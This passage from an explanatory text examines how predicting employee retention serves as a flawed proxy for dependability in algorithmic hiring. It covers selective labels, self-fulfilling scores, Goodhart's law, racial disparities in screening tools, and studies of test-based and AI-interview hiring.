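Evolv's decision meant losing a useful predictor if the client only wanted low turnover, but it may have lost nothing if the goal was dependable people, as the example of long and short commutes showed.

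A retention model would probably also favour people with few other job offers, because it is easier to leave a job when there is another to go to. This is consistent with the fall in turnover at the printing firm during a weak economy, and with the petroleum company's highly rated staff being more likely to quit if their pay grew slowly. Neither case shows how a retention model would score applicants, but it seems plausible that one would learn to score someone with a single past employer and no qualifications above someone whose skills are in demand.

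A model that predicts how long employees will stay could help people whom other employers overlook. If other employers discriminate against a group, its members may stay longer in the jobs they do get, and the model would then give them higher scores. But they might also live further from the office, which would lower their scores. Only the employer's own data can show which effect is larger. Even when the model helps people with few options, it does so because they can't easily leave, and an employer who fills a call centre with them has less reason to raise their pay.

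Reliable transport should help too. This follows fairly directly from the finding about distance, though ten kilometres by car may be an easier journey than four kilometres on two buses. Obermeyer and colleagues list obstacles with transport and child care among the reasons poor patients use less health care. In the hospital, these obstacles made people look healthier than they were, whereas in a call centre they could make people look less dependable than they are.

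The effect of caring duties is harder to predict. An agent whose mother falls ill may have to resign, and a retention model might learn to give lower scores to applicants who seem to have similar duties, for example because they have a gap in employment or ask for fixed shifts. If most carers among the applicants are women, the model would tend to lower women's scores. But a parent who has found a job near the school with suitable hours may stay for years. A centre with rigid shifts would probably record many carers as leavers, but it might record them as its most loyal staff if its shifts were flexible.

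A different label would favour different people. If the centre trained its model on missed shifts, an agent who was about to leave for a better job would no longer be scored lower for it, but a parent with a sick child might be scored lower than before. Supervisors' ratings would favour agents whom supervisors like. Callers' ratings would make the journey to work largely irrelevant but could penalise agents whose accents callers dislike.

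### Tools that look for people like current staff

The largest study of hiring algorithms in real use involved a different label. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used data from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games measuring traits such as planning ability, trust and willingness to take risks. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

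For each model, the employer picked at least 50 current employees in the role, who played the games and received the label 1. Random people from the pymetrics database received the label 0. The models therefore learned to recognise applicants who play like the chosen employees. On average, the models recommended 58 percent of the applicants for a position. The researchers treat the others as rejected, because employers with thousands of applications are unlikely to look at them.

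Overall, the tools recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The researchers then examined each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if one racial group's recommendation rate was less than four fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference was statistically significant. They included only positions with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, and corrected for the number of positions they tested.

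| Type of job | Positions with adverse impact on Black applicants | Positions with adverse impact on Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 5 of 34 | 0 of 36 |
| Business and finance | 16 of 115 | 10 of 140 |
| Computing and mathematics | 8 of 48 | 7 of 61 |
| Architecture and engineering | 2 of 8 | 1 of 10 |
| Legal | 2 of 11 | 1 of 12 |
| Sales | 2 of 64 | 1 of 68 |
| Office and administrative support | 3 of 41 | 2 of 43 |
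| All positions, including other and unclassified jobs | 82 of 772 | 47 of 883 |

Call-centre agents would normally fall under office and administrative support, a category where adverse impact was less common than average. Several rows have too few positions for firm comparisons, and more than half of the positions had no occupation code.

The 82 positions attracted 26 percent of all applications from Black candidates. If the models had recommended every group at the rate of the most often recommended group wherever there was adverse impact, 11,513 more applications from Black candidates and 29,320 more from Asian candidates would have gone forward. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains how an overall average can hide such disparities. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely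 for finance jobs, the two patterns can cancel out.

The company aimed to remove such differences from each model before using it, and the games contain no obvious information about race. The study can't show whether the label caused the remaining differences, because Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models worked. Unlike Obermeyer and colleagues, they also didn't retrain any model on another label. Only about 40 percent of applicants stated their race, so the true number of affected people is probably higher.

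Another part of the study shows more directly how much a person's result can depend on the target. The researchers asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models and got results for 939 of them. Each of the 939 got a recommendation from at least 52 models. An applicant's game answers were the same for every model, and employers influenced the models mainly by choosing which employees to use as examples. But the models were for different jobs, so some of the variation may reflect real differences in what the jobs require.

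In practice, people apply to only a few of those jobs. Among applicants who tried for ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendation, more than if the models' decisions were independent. Changing the target helps an applicant less when the models use the same games and give similar weight to the same traits.

Retention also indirectly affects this label, because an employer can choose its examples only from people who still work there. A manager at the call centre might think its best agent ever was someone who never missed a shift and left after ten months, but that agent would not be there to play the games.

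## Outcomes that are never seen or that the decision changes

The payroll file shows how long each hired agent stayed, including the one who left after ten months. It has no record of the applicants the centre turned down, so nobody knows whether they would have stayed. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes exist only for people an earlier decision-maker selected. It would remain even if retention measured dependability perfectly. To separate it from the faults described so far, suppose for now that every dependable agent stays a year and nobody else does.

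### A record that depends on referrals

Suppose 1,000 people have applied to the call centre, 600 with a short commute and 400 with a long one. The recruiters hired half of the short-commute applicants, roughly at random. They distrusted long commutes, so they hired long-commute applicants only if a current agent strongly recommended them. These recommendations were made by word of mouth and never entered the data.

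| Applicants | Number | Would stay a year | Hired | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short commute | 600 | 390 (65%) | 300 | 195 |
| Long commute, strong referral | 80 | 64 (80%) | 80 | 64 |
| Long commute, no referral | 320 | 144 (45%) | 0 | Unknown |

In the payroll file, 80 percent of the long-commute agents stayed, compared with 65 percent of the others. A model trained on that file will give higher scores to applicants with long commutes. But of all 400 such applicants, only 208, or 52 percent, would have stayed. Every label in the file is correct, but the long-commute labels describe people with a referral, and the model uses them to score people without one.

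Holding back some records as a test set wouldn't expose the mistake, because the same recruiters also chose the agents in those records. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general problem that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process people want to improve.

Statisticians can sometimes correct such a record by weighting it. Suppose the recruiters had recorded who had a referral and had also hired a random 40 of the 320 applicants without one, and 18 of those 40 stayed. Each of the 40 represents eight applicants, so about 8 × 18 = 144 of the 320 would have stayed. Adding the 64 applicants with referrals who stayed gives 208, the correct total.

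Weighting works only if the recruiters hired at least a few applicants of every kind. In the original example, they hired none of the 320 applicants without a referral, so there are no outcomes from that group to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this condition is rarely reasonable, because the cases experts find easiest to reject never appear in the data.

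The record must also contain whatever the recruiters acted on. When it doesn't, the data may give only a range, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows for some ways of measuring a model's errors. The figure for long commutes could be anywhere from 16 percent, if none of the 320 applicants with unknown outcomes would have stayed, to 96 percent, if all of them would have.

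### Trying uncertain applicants

Retraining corrects some of these mistakes. If the centre follows the model, it will hire long-commute applicants without referrals, many will leave, and their records will lower the next model's estimate. Retraining does not correct a score that is too low, because the centre stops hiring the people who receive it.

Suppose the file of 2,000 past agents includes only 40 with long commutes. A manager desperate for staff hired all 40 in one week without interviews, and 16 stayed. The model gives long-commute applicants a score of 0.40 and everyone else 0.65. Long-commute applicants would stay as often as anyone else if they were hired in the usual way, but the centre never finds out because their low scores keep them from being hired.

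Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, treat hiring as a "bandit" problem. The name comes from slot machines: a gambler has to decide whether to keep playing the machine that has paid best so far or try another that might pay better. They compared two programs for choosing whom to interview. One was an ordinary supervised model, which picks the applicants with the best estimated chance of success. The other adds a bonus for uncertainty:

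score = estimated chance of success + 1.96 × uncertainty.

With a single feature, the uncertainty is the applicant's distance from the average on that feature, divided by the square root of the sum of squared distances in the past records. The bonus is 0.31 for the call centre's long-commute applicants and less than 0.01 for the others. The long-commute applicants therefore score 0.71 and the others 0.66, so the centre hires the long-commute applicants. If it hires 160 more of them, their bonus shrinks to 0.13. If 104 of those hires stay, the estimate for long-commute applicants rises to 0.60 and the centre keeps hiring them. If only 64 stay, the estimate remains at 0.40, their score falls to 0.53, and the centre stops hiring them.

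The data came from a large American company hiring for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. It received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019 and interviewed 4,892 of the applicants. The label was whether an interviewed applicant was hired, so the roughly 94 percent who were not interviewed had no outcome. Li and colleagues trained both programs on applicants from before 2018. They then took the later applicants 100 at a time, let each program choose among them, and added any known outcomes to its training data.

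| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Women's share | Estimated share who would be hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring program | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both programs chose much better than the recruiters by this measure. The supervised model cut the Black and Hispanic share by more than half. The exploring program more than doubled it because it gave a larger bonus to applicants with unusual backgrounds, though nobody had programmed it to seek diversity. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the exploring program's share fell from 24 to 14 percent, still higher than the recruiters' figure.

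The recruiters' 10 percent is a count, but Li and colleagues estimated the two programs' hiring rates by weighting. Hidden referrals are less of a worry here than at the imaginary call centre, because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that the researchers couldn't. Applicants were also randomly assigned to recruiters, some of whom were much stricter than others. If the recruiters had been spotting strengths that the data missed, the few applicants who got past the strict ones should have done better in interviews than those who got past the lenient ones, but they didn't.

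The study is less informative about how the programs learn, because it replayed old records. If the exploring program selected 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed five, it could learn only from those five. Neither program visibly learned anything over the 16 months. The exploring program learned faster than the other in a simulation where the researchers made one group's applicants steadily better until all of them would have been hired.

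Like many labels of this kind, this one records what the company's own managers liked, and only 296 of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had a performance rating. So the results don't show that either program would find dependable people.

A call centre would have to do more to learn about an uncertain applicant than this company, which only had to interview them. To find out whether someone stays twelve months, the centre must hire them, train them and wait a year. If it goes badly, an applicant who gave up another job to come also loses out.

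### Five sources of bias in the label

Missing outcomes are one of several problems that arise because a label is the product of earlier decisions. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, sort these problems with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The recorded features and anything else that the decision-maker knows influence the decision. In many settings the decision then influences both the construct and the label. The researchers use "target variable bias" for any systematic difference between the two, and they identify five sources:

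| Source | What happens | Call-centre example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the construct | Agents with long bus journeys leave sooner, however dependable they are |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | Some agents stayed because they had a mentor |
| Selective labels | The outcome is known only under one decision | Nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have stayed |
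| Selection bias | Past decisions favoured some kinds of people | The file contains few agents with long commutes |
| Confounding | Something outside the record influenced both decision and outcome | A referral got the agent hired and also went with staying |

The referral example combined the last three. Measurement error can occur in any prediction task, but the other four arise only when a decision affects the outcome. Hiring decisions do this, unlike guesses about how many jellybeans are in a jar, which don't change the number.

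Guerdan and colleagues examined 72 experiments, mostly from 2018 to 2022, on how people make decisions with the help of a model's predictions. Of these, 66 were designed as if the label were the same as the quality it was meant to measure, the person and the model had the same information, and the decision didn't affect the outcome. One of the other six concerned hiring, and it looked at selection bias. None of the six varied how the decision affected the outcome, so an employer can't learn from this research what happens when supervisors act on a retention score.

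### When a low score causes the departure

Supervisors may also see the "reliability score" shown on the recruiter's screen. If a low score leads a supervisor to expect an agent to leave, the supervisor might reasonably give the good shifts and the training to someone else. If the agent leaves as a result, the payroll file will appear to confirm the score.

An example shows why routine monitoring may not catch this. Suppose the centre employs 100 agents with short commutes and 100 with long ones, and all of them have a mentor. Eighty of the short-commute agents stay, as do 60 of the long-commute agents, and the model gives the two groups scores of 0.80 and 0.60. To save money, the centre now keeps mentors only for agents with the higher score. The short-commute agents are unaffected, but only 40 of the long-commute agents stay without mentors.

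Twenty more people have left, and the model looks better. Its score on the standard measure of ranking ability, where 0.5 is chance, rises from 0.62 to 0.71 because the difference between the groups has grown. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen in medicine when doctors withhold a useful treatment from patients predicted to do badly. The proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a treatment that previously went to everyone or no one.

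The ranking measure can also fall when a policy works. If nobody had a mentor at first and the centre gave one to each agent with a low score, twenty more agents would stay and the measure would fall from 0.71 to 0.62. A manager who judged the policy by that measure alone would drop it.

Comparing the scores with the actual rates would reveal the change in the harmful case, since only 40 percent of the agents with a score of 0.60 stayed. But if the builders respond by retraining, the new model will give long-commute agents 0.40, and the same comparison will show no problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that affect their own outcomes, describes this kind of reinforcement and its reverse. In the reverse case, agents stay because of their mentors, the next model gives them high scores for staying, and the centre may withdraw the mentors. The review notes that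 repeated retraining can make a model's predictions swing back and forth.

Some self-fulfilling scores cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. A low score might lead to night shifts that make an agent quit, when the agent would have left for the warehouse regardless. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls such predictions "operative" and those that change the outcome "transformative", and argues that both get in the way of learning. The centre can't tell from its records which agents it drove away.

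A retention score doesn't show who would benefit from help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* distinguishes helping the people who would be at greatest risk without help from helping those whose chances would improve most with it. If a mentor would raise one agent's chance of staying from 20 to 25 percent and another's from 50 to 75, the first agent is at greater risk, but the second would benefit more. A model trained on a mixture of agents with and without mentors doesn't properly estimate either the risk without a mentor or the benefit of having one.

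The best workplace evidence concerns biased managers rather than scores. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2016) studied new cashiers in a French grocery chain whose schedules paired them with different managers on different days, nearly at random. The cashiers were on six-month trial contracts at 34 stores, according to NBER's *Managers' Bias and Workers' Job Performance* (2017). On days with a manager whom a psychological test had identified as biased, minority cashiers, but not majority cashiers, were absent more often, spent less time at work and scanned items more slowly.

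On average the two groups performed equally well, but on days with unbiased managers the minority cashiers did significantly better. Glover and colleagues think the biased managers interacted less with minority staff, who then made less effort. If a developer had used these attendance records as a label, the model's predictions about minority cashiers would have partly reflected their managers' bias.

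This shows that a manager's attitude can change the behaviour that an employer records. It doesn't show that a low score produces the same attitude, though that seems likely if managers believe the score. The retail-chain study of the Employee Reliability Inventory can't determine whether it does, because store managers had seen the scores of the workers they later rated. SHRM, the American human resources association, has reported experts' concerns that employers misuse scores that predict which current staff are likely to quit, but these are opinions, not measured effects.

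### When people are rewarded for the label

Scores and targets also change behaviour when people know about them. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

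In the same year, the management scholar Steven Kerr made a related argument in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, the article whose title Mullainathan and Obermeyer adapted for theirs. He argued that organisations often reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another, and are then puzzled when they don't get the second. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but mostly reward research.

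In one of Kerr's cases, similar to the call centre example, an insurance company hoped for good work, but staff who were absent or late three times within six months lost their merit raise. The rule counted occasions, not days, so a worker already on a second absence could stay at home until the first was more than six months old. The company was rewarding a kind of attendance instead of good work, and its rule could even encourage longer absences.

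Applicants and managers have different incentives under a retention model, and they damage different parts of the system. Applicants can change their features. Someone who has heard that short stays in earlier jobs count against them may leave a four-month job off the form, or say on the questionnaire that they prefer routine. People still stay or leave as before, so the label isn't affected, but the features predict it less well. The builders will eventually notice because the model's accuracy falls.

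Researchers have observed something like this in hiring. A 2006 meta-analysis by Scott Birkeland and colleagues found that job applicants describe themselves as more conscientious than non-applicants do on the same kinds of personality test. This is good evidence that applicants adjust their answers, but it doesn't show how much those adjustments worsen a model's predictions of retention. Applicants can also make real changes. Someone who moves closer to the office to get the job really is more likely to stay, but is no more dependable than before.

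Managers can change the label by delaying dismissals. Suppose that, of every 100 agents the centre hires, 70 are dependable. In an ordinary year, 15 of the dependable agents leave for other jobs. Of the 30 undependable ones, 8 quit and managers dismiss 12. That leaves 65 agents, of whom 10, or 15 percent, are undependable. Now suppose the centre offers managers a bonus for twelve-month retention, and they put off all 12 dismissals until the agents have been there a year. Retention rises to 77 percent, but 22 of the 77 agents who stay, or 29 percent, are undependable. An agent who stays is then hardly more likely to be dependable than a new hire.

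A model trained on the new records might predict retention as accurately as the old one did. The argument about managers, though, rests on their incentives and on parallels such as Kerr's insurer, not on a measured effect of retention targets. An employer with such a bonus could check its payroll file for the effect, which would appear as a cluster of dismissals in the thirteenth month.

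## The case for predicting retention

An employer could accept every criticism of the twelve-month label so far and still want to use it, because most of them matter only if someone takes staying as a sign of dependability. A call centre that loses half its agents every year may simply want to lose fewer. It could defend a retention model like this:

1. Replacing people is expensive, so an employer has a good reason to prefer applicants who will stay.
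2. Payroll records who stayed, and a supervisor who dislikes an agent can't mark down a date.
3. Without the model, recruiters would choose, and their judgement is also an imperfect proxy for how people will turn out.
4. People chosen because they are likely to stay do their work no worse than others.

The employer may therefore hire based on predicted retention. Reliability isn't a premise of this argument, so showing that employees who stay aren't especially reliable doesn't refute it.

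### What a short stay costs

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of simple service work. They couldn't name the job but compared it to call-centre work, data entry and grading standardised tests. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, and about one in six lasted only a month. Every firm paid new hires during training, which took from a week or two to a couple of months or more.

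Because employees train before they do useful work, the amount of useful work they do rises faster than the length of their stay. If training takes 21 days, someone who leaves after 99 days has worked for 78 of them. Someone who stays 25 percent longer, about 124 days, has worked for 103, which is 32 percent more work for the same training.

A hiring test helped these firms keep employees longer. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their computer skills, personality, reasoning and reactions to situations at work, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The test's supplier had looked for answers that predicted later success in the job, and it advertised the test as a way to reduce turnover. Locations adopted the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it, allowing for location, month of hire and local unemployment.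 Across nearly 266,000 hires, people hired with the test stayed just over 25 percent longer, and the share who lasted a year rose by 7.5 percentage points. Firms that expect to benefit from such a test are more likely to buy one, so other employers might gain less.

Even if turnover is expensive, one can object to reducing it by selecting applicants who are predicted to stay. Payroll records could show the same fall in departures whether a centre improved the job, by raising pay or fixing its shift pattern, or just hired people with few other offers. Hoffman and colleagues don't estimate the cost of a departure, so an employer can't use their results to work out whether a test would save more than a pay rise.

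The employer can reply that it may do both, and that a quick departure is bad for the worker too. Economists often treat length of stay as a sign of how well a person and a job suit each other. On that view, a retention model steers people away from jobs they would soon regret taking. The reply is convincing for very early departures, since someone who quits in the third week has probably learned something about the job. It is much weaker for someone who leaves in month eleven and may just have found a better job.

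### Whether an end date can be prejudiced

Supervisors' ratings partly reflect whom supervisors like, and the date an employee leaves seems to avoid that problem. Employers might still worry that hiring tests that increase retention will shut out minority applicants, who tend to score lower on many standardised tests. Autor and Scarborough (2004), in *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, examined this concern at an American retail chain with 1,363 stores.

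Until June 1999, applicants filled in a short paper form and the store manager interviewed whoever looked promising. Over the following year, every store switched to a computer application that included a 100-item personality test covering conscientiousness, agreeableness and extroversion. Managers still interviewed applicants and decided whom to hire, but they now saw each applicant's score. Fewer than 1 percent of the people they hired came from the lowest-scoring quarter.

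Autor and Scarborough compared 25,561 store workers hired without a job test with 8,363 hired with one. The stores began using the test on different dates, which made it possible to separate its effect from general trends. Typical length of stay rose by 10 to 12 percent, with large gains for both minority and white workers. On average, Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations below white applicants on the test, and Hispanic applicants scored 0.12 below, but the racial mix of hires didn't measurably change.

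Their explanation is that managers learned nothing new from the test about the groups as a whole. If interviews already led managers to rate minority applicants lower by about as much as the test did, adding the test mostly helps them choose better within each group. Scarborough worked for the company that supplied the test, but the agreement for using its data required only that the conclusions be factually accurate.

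A supervisor's prejudice can affect when an employee leaves, even if a payroll clerk records the end date without prejudice. The supervisor can dismiss someone unfairly, give them the worst shifts or make them want to quit. The French supermarket study found that biased managers changed how minority cashiers behaved at work, which could easily affect how long people stay. At the American chain, white workers generally stayed longer than minority workers, but end dates don't show whether managers contributed to the difference.

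This also limits one of Autor and Scarborough's stronger conclusions. They argue from a simulation that both the test and the old interviews were probably unbiased, meaning that neither understated minority applicants' productivity. But they measured productivity by length of stay. If some minority workers left early because of how managers treated them, a test could match the record of who stayed and still understate what those workers could do.

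A defender of retention can fairly answer that ratings have the same problem, usually to a greater degree, because a prejudiced supervisor can lower a rating without anyone leaving. The finding on hiring also doesn't depend on how productivity is measured, because it is a count of who got jobs. But it does depend on the test, since a model that used home addresses and job histories would have more ways to learn how length of stay differs between groups than one that used a questionnaire about three personality traits.

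### Recruiters as the alternative

Autor and Scarborough retell a story from Sanford Jacoby's book on industrial relations about a Philadelphia factory in the early twentieth century. Foremen there threw apples into a crowd of job-seekers and hired the men who caught them. Even a mediocre retention model could beat that method, and a fair assessment should compare a model with what recruiters actually do.

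Hoffman and colleagues could make such a comparison at the 15 service firms because hiring managers there could overrule the test. The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant over an unhired green one, or a red applicant over an unhired yellow or green one. They divided the count by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each colour. The yellow applicant was chosen over two unhired greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the manager's exception rate is 33 percent. The average rate in the data was 22 percent.

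Managers who more frequently overruled the test hired people who left sooner. They should have made better hires if they were overruling it mainly because they had spotted something it missed. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6 percent shorter. Locations where managers often overruled the test also gained less from it. The test lengthened stays by about 25 percent at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 percent at one a standard deviation above average.

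Some exceptions have an innocent explanation. The researchers could see who was hired but not who received an offer, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have overruled the test. The pattern remained when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. They also followed applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14 percent longer and passed-over yellows about 12 percent longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference too uncertain to mean much.

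Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. That seems right if the aim is to hire people who stay longer. But it would be a mistake to extend the finding to every job, because these managers were recruiters who generally didn't supervise the people they hired, and the work was simple and solitary. A team leader choosing a colleague for a complicated job may know many more things that a test would miss.

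### An experiment with AI interviewers

A more recent experiment, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), varied how recruiters got their information. The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. For all three groups, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to make an offer.

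These recruiters already used predicted retention, because the risk that an applicant would leave soon was one of four things they judged in an interview. The company also measured the quality of its hiring by whether people started the job and stayed at least a month. By that measure, the AI interviews did better:

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
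| Received an offer | 1,179 (8.7%) | 3,904 (9.7%) |
| Started the job | 763 (5.6%) | 2,653 (6.6%) |
| Still employed after a month | 626 (4.6%) | 2,172 (5.4%) |
| Of those who started, still employed after a month | 82.0% | 81.9% |

The paper's headline result, a 17 percent rise in retention among all applicants, comes from the fourth row. The last row, which follows from the two above it, shows no difference. More of the applicants interviewed by AI got offers and turned up for work, but those who turned up were no more likely to last the month.

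Among people who accepted an offer, 60.1 percent of the AI group and 56.5 percent of the human group were still employed after a month, a relative difference of 6 percent. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from Jabarian's university, wrongly applies that 6 percent to people who accepted and started. The equal retention figures for people who started don't prove that the interviewer had no effect on staying, because those people may differ between the two groups in other ways. A retention rate for everyone who accepted also depends on whether they showed up on the first day. Showing up is useful to an employer, and arguably closer to dependability than staying is, but many people wouldn't call it retention.

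When Jabarian and Henkel surveyed 173 of the company's recruiters, 48 percent expected lower retention after AI interviews, 39 percent expected no difference and 13 percent expected higher retention. Most of them were wrong if retention is counted from the accepted offer, but the 39 percent who expected no difference were right if it is counted from the first day at work.

The experiment supports the case for a retention model only indirectly, because it compared two ways of interviewing and humans made every hiring decision. AI interviews covered more topics on average (6.8 against 5.5), which may have given recruiters more information. The company had no role in the analysis, though Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

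### Whether people who stay do worse work

A manager who overrules a test might be accepting a shorter stay in exchange for something better. An applicant could seem likely to leave within six months but do excellent work until then. If managers were good at finding such people, it would be unfair to judge the managers by how long their hires stayed.

Hoffman and colleagues could check this for 62,427 workers at six of the firms, using the tasks each completed per hour, such as calls in a call centre. The average was 8.4. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who completed about 0.11 fewer tasks per hour, though allowing for chance, the true difference could be anything from 0.30 fewer to 0.08 more. Overruling the test therefore brought no noticeable gain in speed to make up for the shorter stays. Workers who stayed longer also tended to complete more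 tasks per hour.

But speed is only a small part of good work, and an agent can complete more calls per hour by rushing callers off the line. The measure averages output only over the days on which a worker had a recorded output, so an agent who misses every other Monday scores no lower. Output figures were available for only about a quarter of hires, all of whom had stayed long enough to finish training. The check rules out a large trade-off between staying and working fast, but it doesn't measure punctuality, attendance or honesty.

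The retail study does not measure output. Autor and Scarborough call longer stays a gain in productivity, although they make the simplifying assumption in their theoretical model that length of stay is unrelated to ability. In a 2005 draft, they also reported that the test slightly reduced how often the chain fired people for cause. Those firings are the study's closest measure of dependability, though managers decided whom to fire.

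In a revised version of their paper on the AI interviews, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) added that the productivity of hired workers did not decline. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that only some hires had performance records and that the three performance measures covered different sets of workers and months. Within those records, the productivity differences were neither statistically significant nor large enough to matter. Other experiments measure less. *Better Together* (2025), for instance, tested AI-assisted interviews for technical jobs but reports neither how long people stayed nor how productive they were.

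An employer defending a retention model can argue that it need only show that choosing people who stay doesn't make the work worse, not that it improves the work. For simple service jobs, the evidence on speed supports this and is consistent with the earlier finding that people who stay are, if anything, slightly better performers on average. An employer that cares about careful or honest work would still need records of those qualities.

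### What a vendor's comparison can establish

Companies that sell hiring software often present retention as proof that their scores identify good people. Eightfold AI does this in a blog post, *Retaining and growing talent through skills-based hiring*, about its Match Score, which rates how well a candidate's skills fit a job. Eightfold recommends choosing people "on the basis of ability, not proxies". The post's main evidence is that about 78 percent of hires who scored at least 4.0 were still employed after twelve months, compared with 73 percent of those who scored lower.

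The analysis covers about 377,000 employees, so a five-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the figures are right, people with high scores did stay longer on average at the employers Eightfold studied. But the score may not predict who will stay in a particular job, because the post describes no adjustment for employer, occupation or pay, and differences between employers could explain the whole gap.

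Suppose one employer keeps 85 percent of its hires for a year and another keeps 65 percent, regardless of the hires' scores. If 65 percent of the high scorers work for the first employer and the rest for the second, their overall retention is 0.65 × 85 + 0.35 × 65 = 78 percent. If only 40 percent of the low scorers work for the first employer, their overall retention is 0.40 × 85 + 0.60 × 65 = 73 percent. These two overall rates match Eightfold's figures, but the score would not help either employer predict who will stay.

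Eightfold reports a larger gap in retail, where 72 percent of high scorers and 54 percent of the others were still employed after about four months. Looking at one industry removes some of the differences between employers, but retail still includes head-office accountants and temporary Christmas staff. The comparison also covers only people who were hired, so the gap among all applicants could be larger or smaller.

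The post also reports promotions. Within two years, high scorers had received nearly 50 percent more promotions per person than low scorers, and the five-point gap in retention is too small to explain that difference. Promotion is better evidence than retention of how an employer values someone's work. But some employers promote people much faster than others, and promotions depend on managers' opinions, which a retention label was supposed to avoid.

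Eightfold also estimates that using the score could raise retention by about 1 percent, saving a company with 10,000 employees $5 million a year. If that means 100 fewer departures, each departure would have to cost $50,000. That may be reasonable for engineers, but it is hard to believe for call centre workers who would have left after three months. An employer should repeat the calculation with its own costs.

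### "Will probably stay" and "is reliable"

A recruiter could take an applicant's score as evidence that the person will probably stay or that the person is reliable. Hiring tests can provide some evidence about staying, but a good score usually supports only the weaker claim that someone is more likely to stay than a similar applicant with a worse score. The results from the 15 service firms imply that about a third of hires lasted a year without the test and about two fifths with it, so most people hired with the test still left within the year. Among Eightfold's employers, by contrast, even a low scorer would probably stay, though a similar applicant with a better score would be more likely to.

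The best argument for inferring reliability from retention comes from people who leave early. In the experiment in the Philippines, employers initiated about 41 percent of departures among people who had started work, mainly because of frequent absence or failed performance checks. Most of the other leavers had taken another job, gone back to school or had family duties. If the same split applies to the first month, then of every 100 people who started, 18 left, and about 7 of them gave the employer some reason to doubt their dependability, while most of the other 11 did not. The record shows only that employers had not yet dismissed the 82 who stayed.

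A call centre could reasonably use a retention score to choose between two applicants who seem equally good. It would need other evidence before letting an agent handle gift vouchers unsupervised, or before telling a rejected applicant that they had seemed unreliable.

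## How to test a label and what to do when it fails

An employer with no record of dependability can't directly check whether a label measures it. Psychologists had the same difficulty with tests of anxiety and intelligence, and in the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what publishers should investigate before selling a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) how to judge a measure when there is no fully adequate criterion to compare it with.

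### Evidence without a perfect criterion

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" describes a hypothetical test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester only wants to predict sweating, that correlation is enough. But if the tester says the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone can object that it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. The tester then needs more evidence. Suppose the test also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of who is tense and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains this pattern much better than ambition does.

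A call centre needs one correlation to show that a score predicts who stays, but to show that the score measures reliability, it needs a pattern of results that other factors, such as a short commute, would not produce.

Cronbach and Meehl also warn against assuming that a measure is correct because it serves as the criterion. In their example, a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. That rating may be no better as evidence than the test it is used to check. Similarly, if supervisors' ratings disagree with the retention column, the ratings could be wrong, both measures could be wrong, or "dependability" could be two qualities that need separate names.

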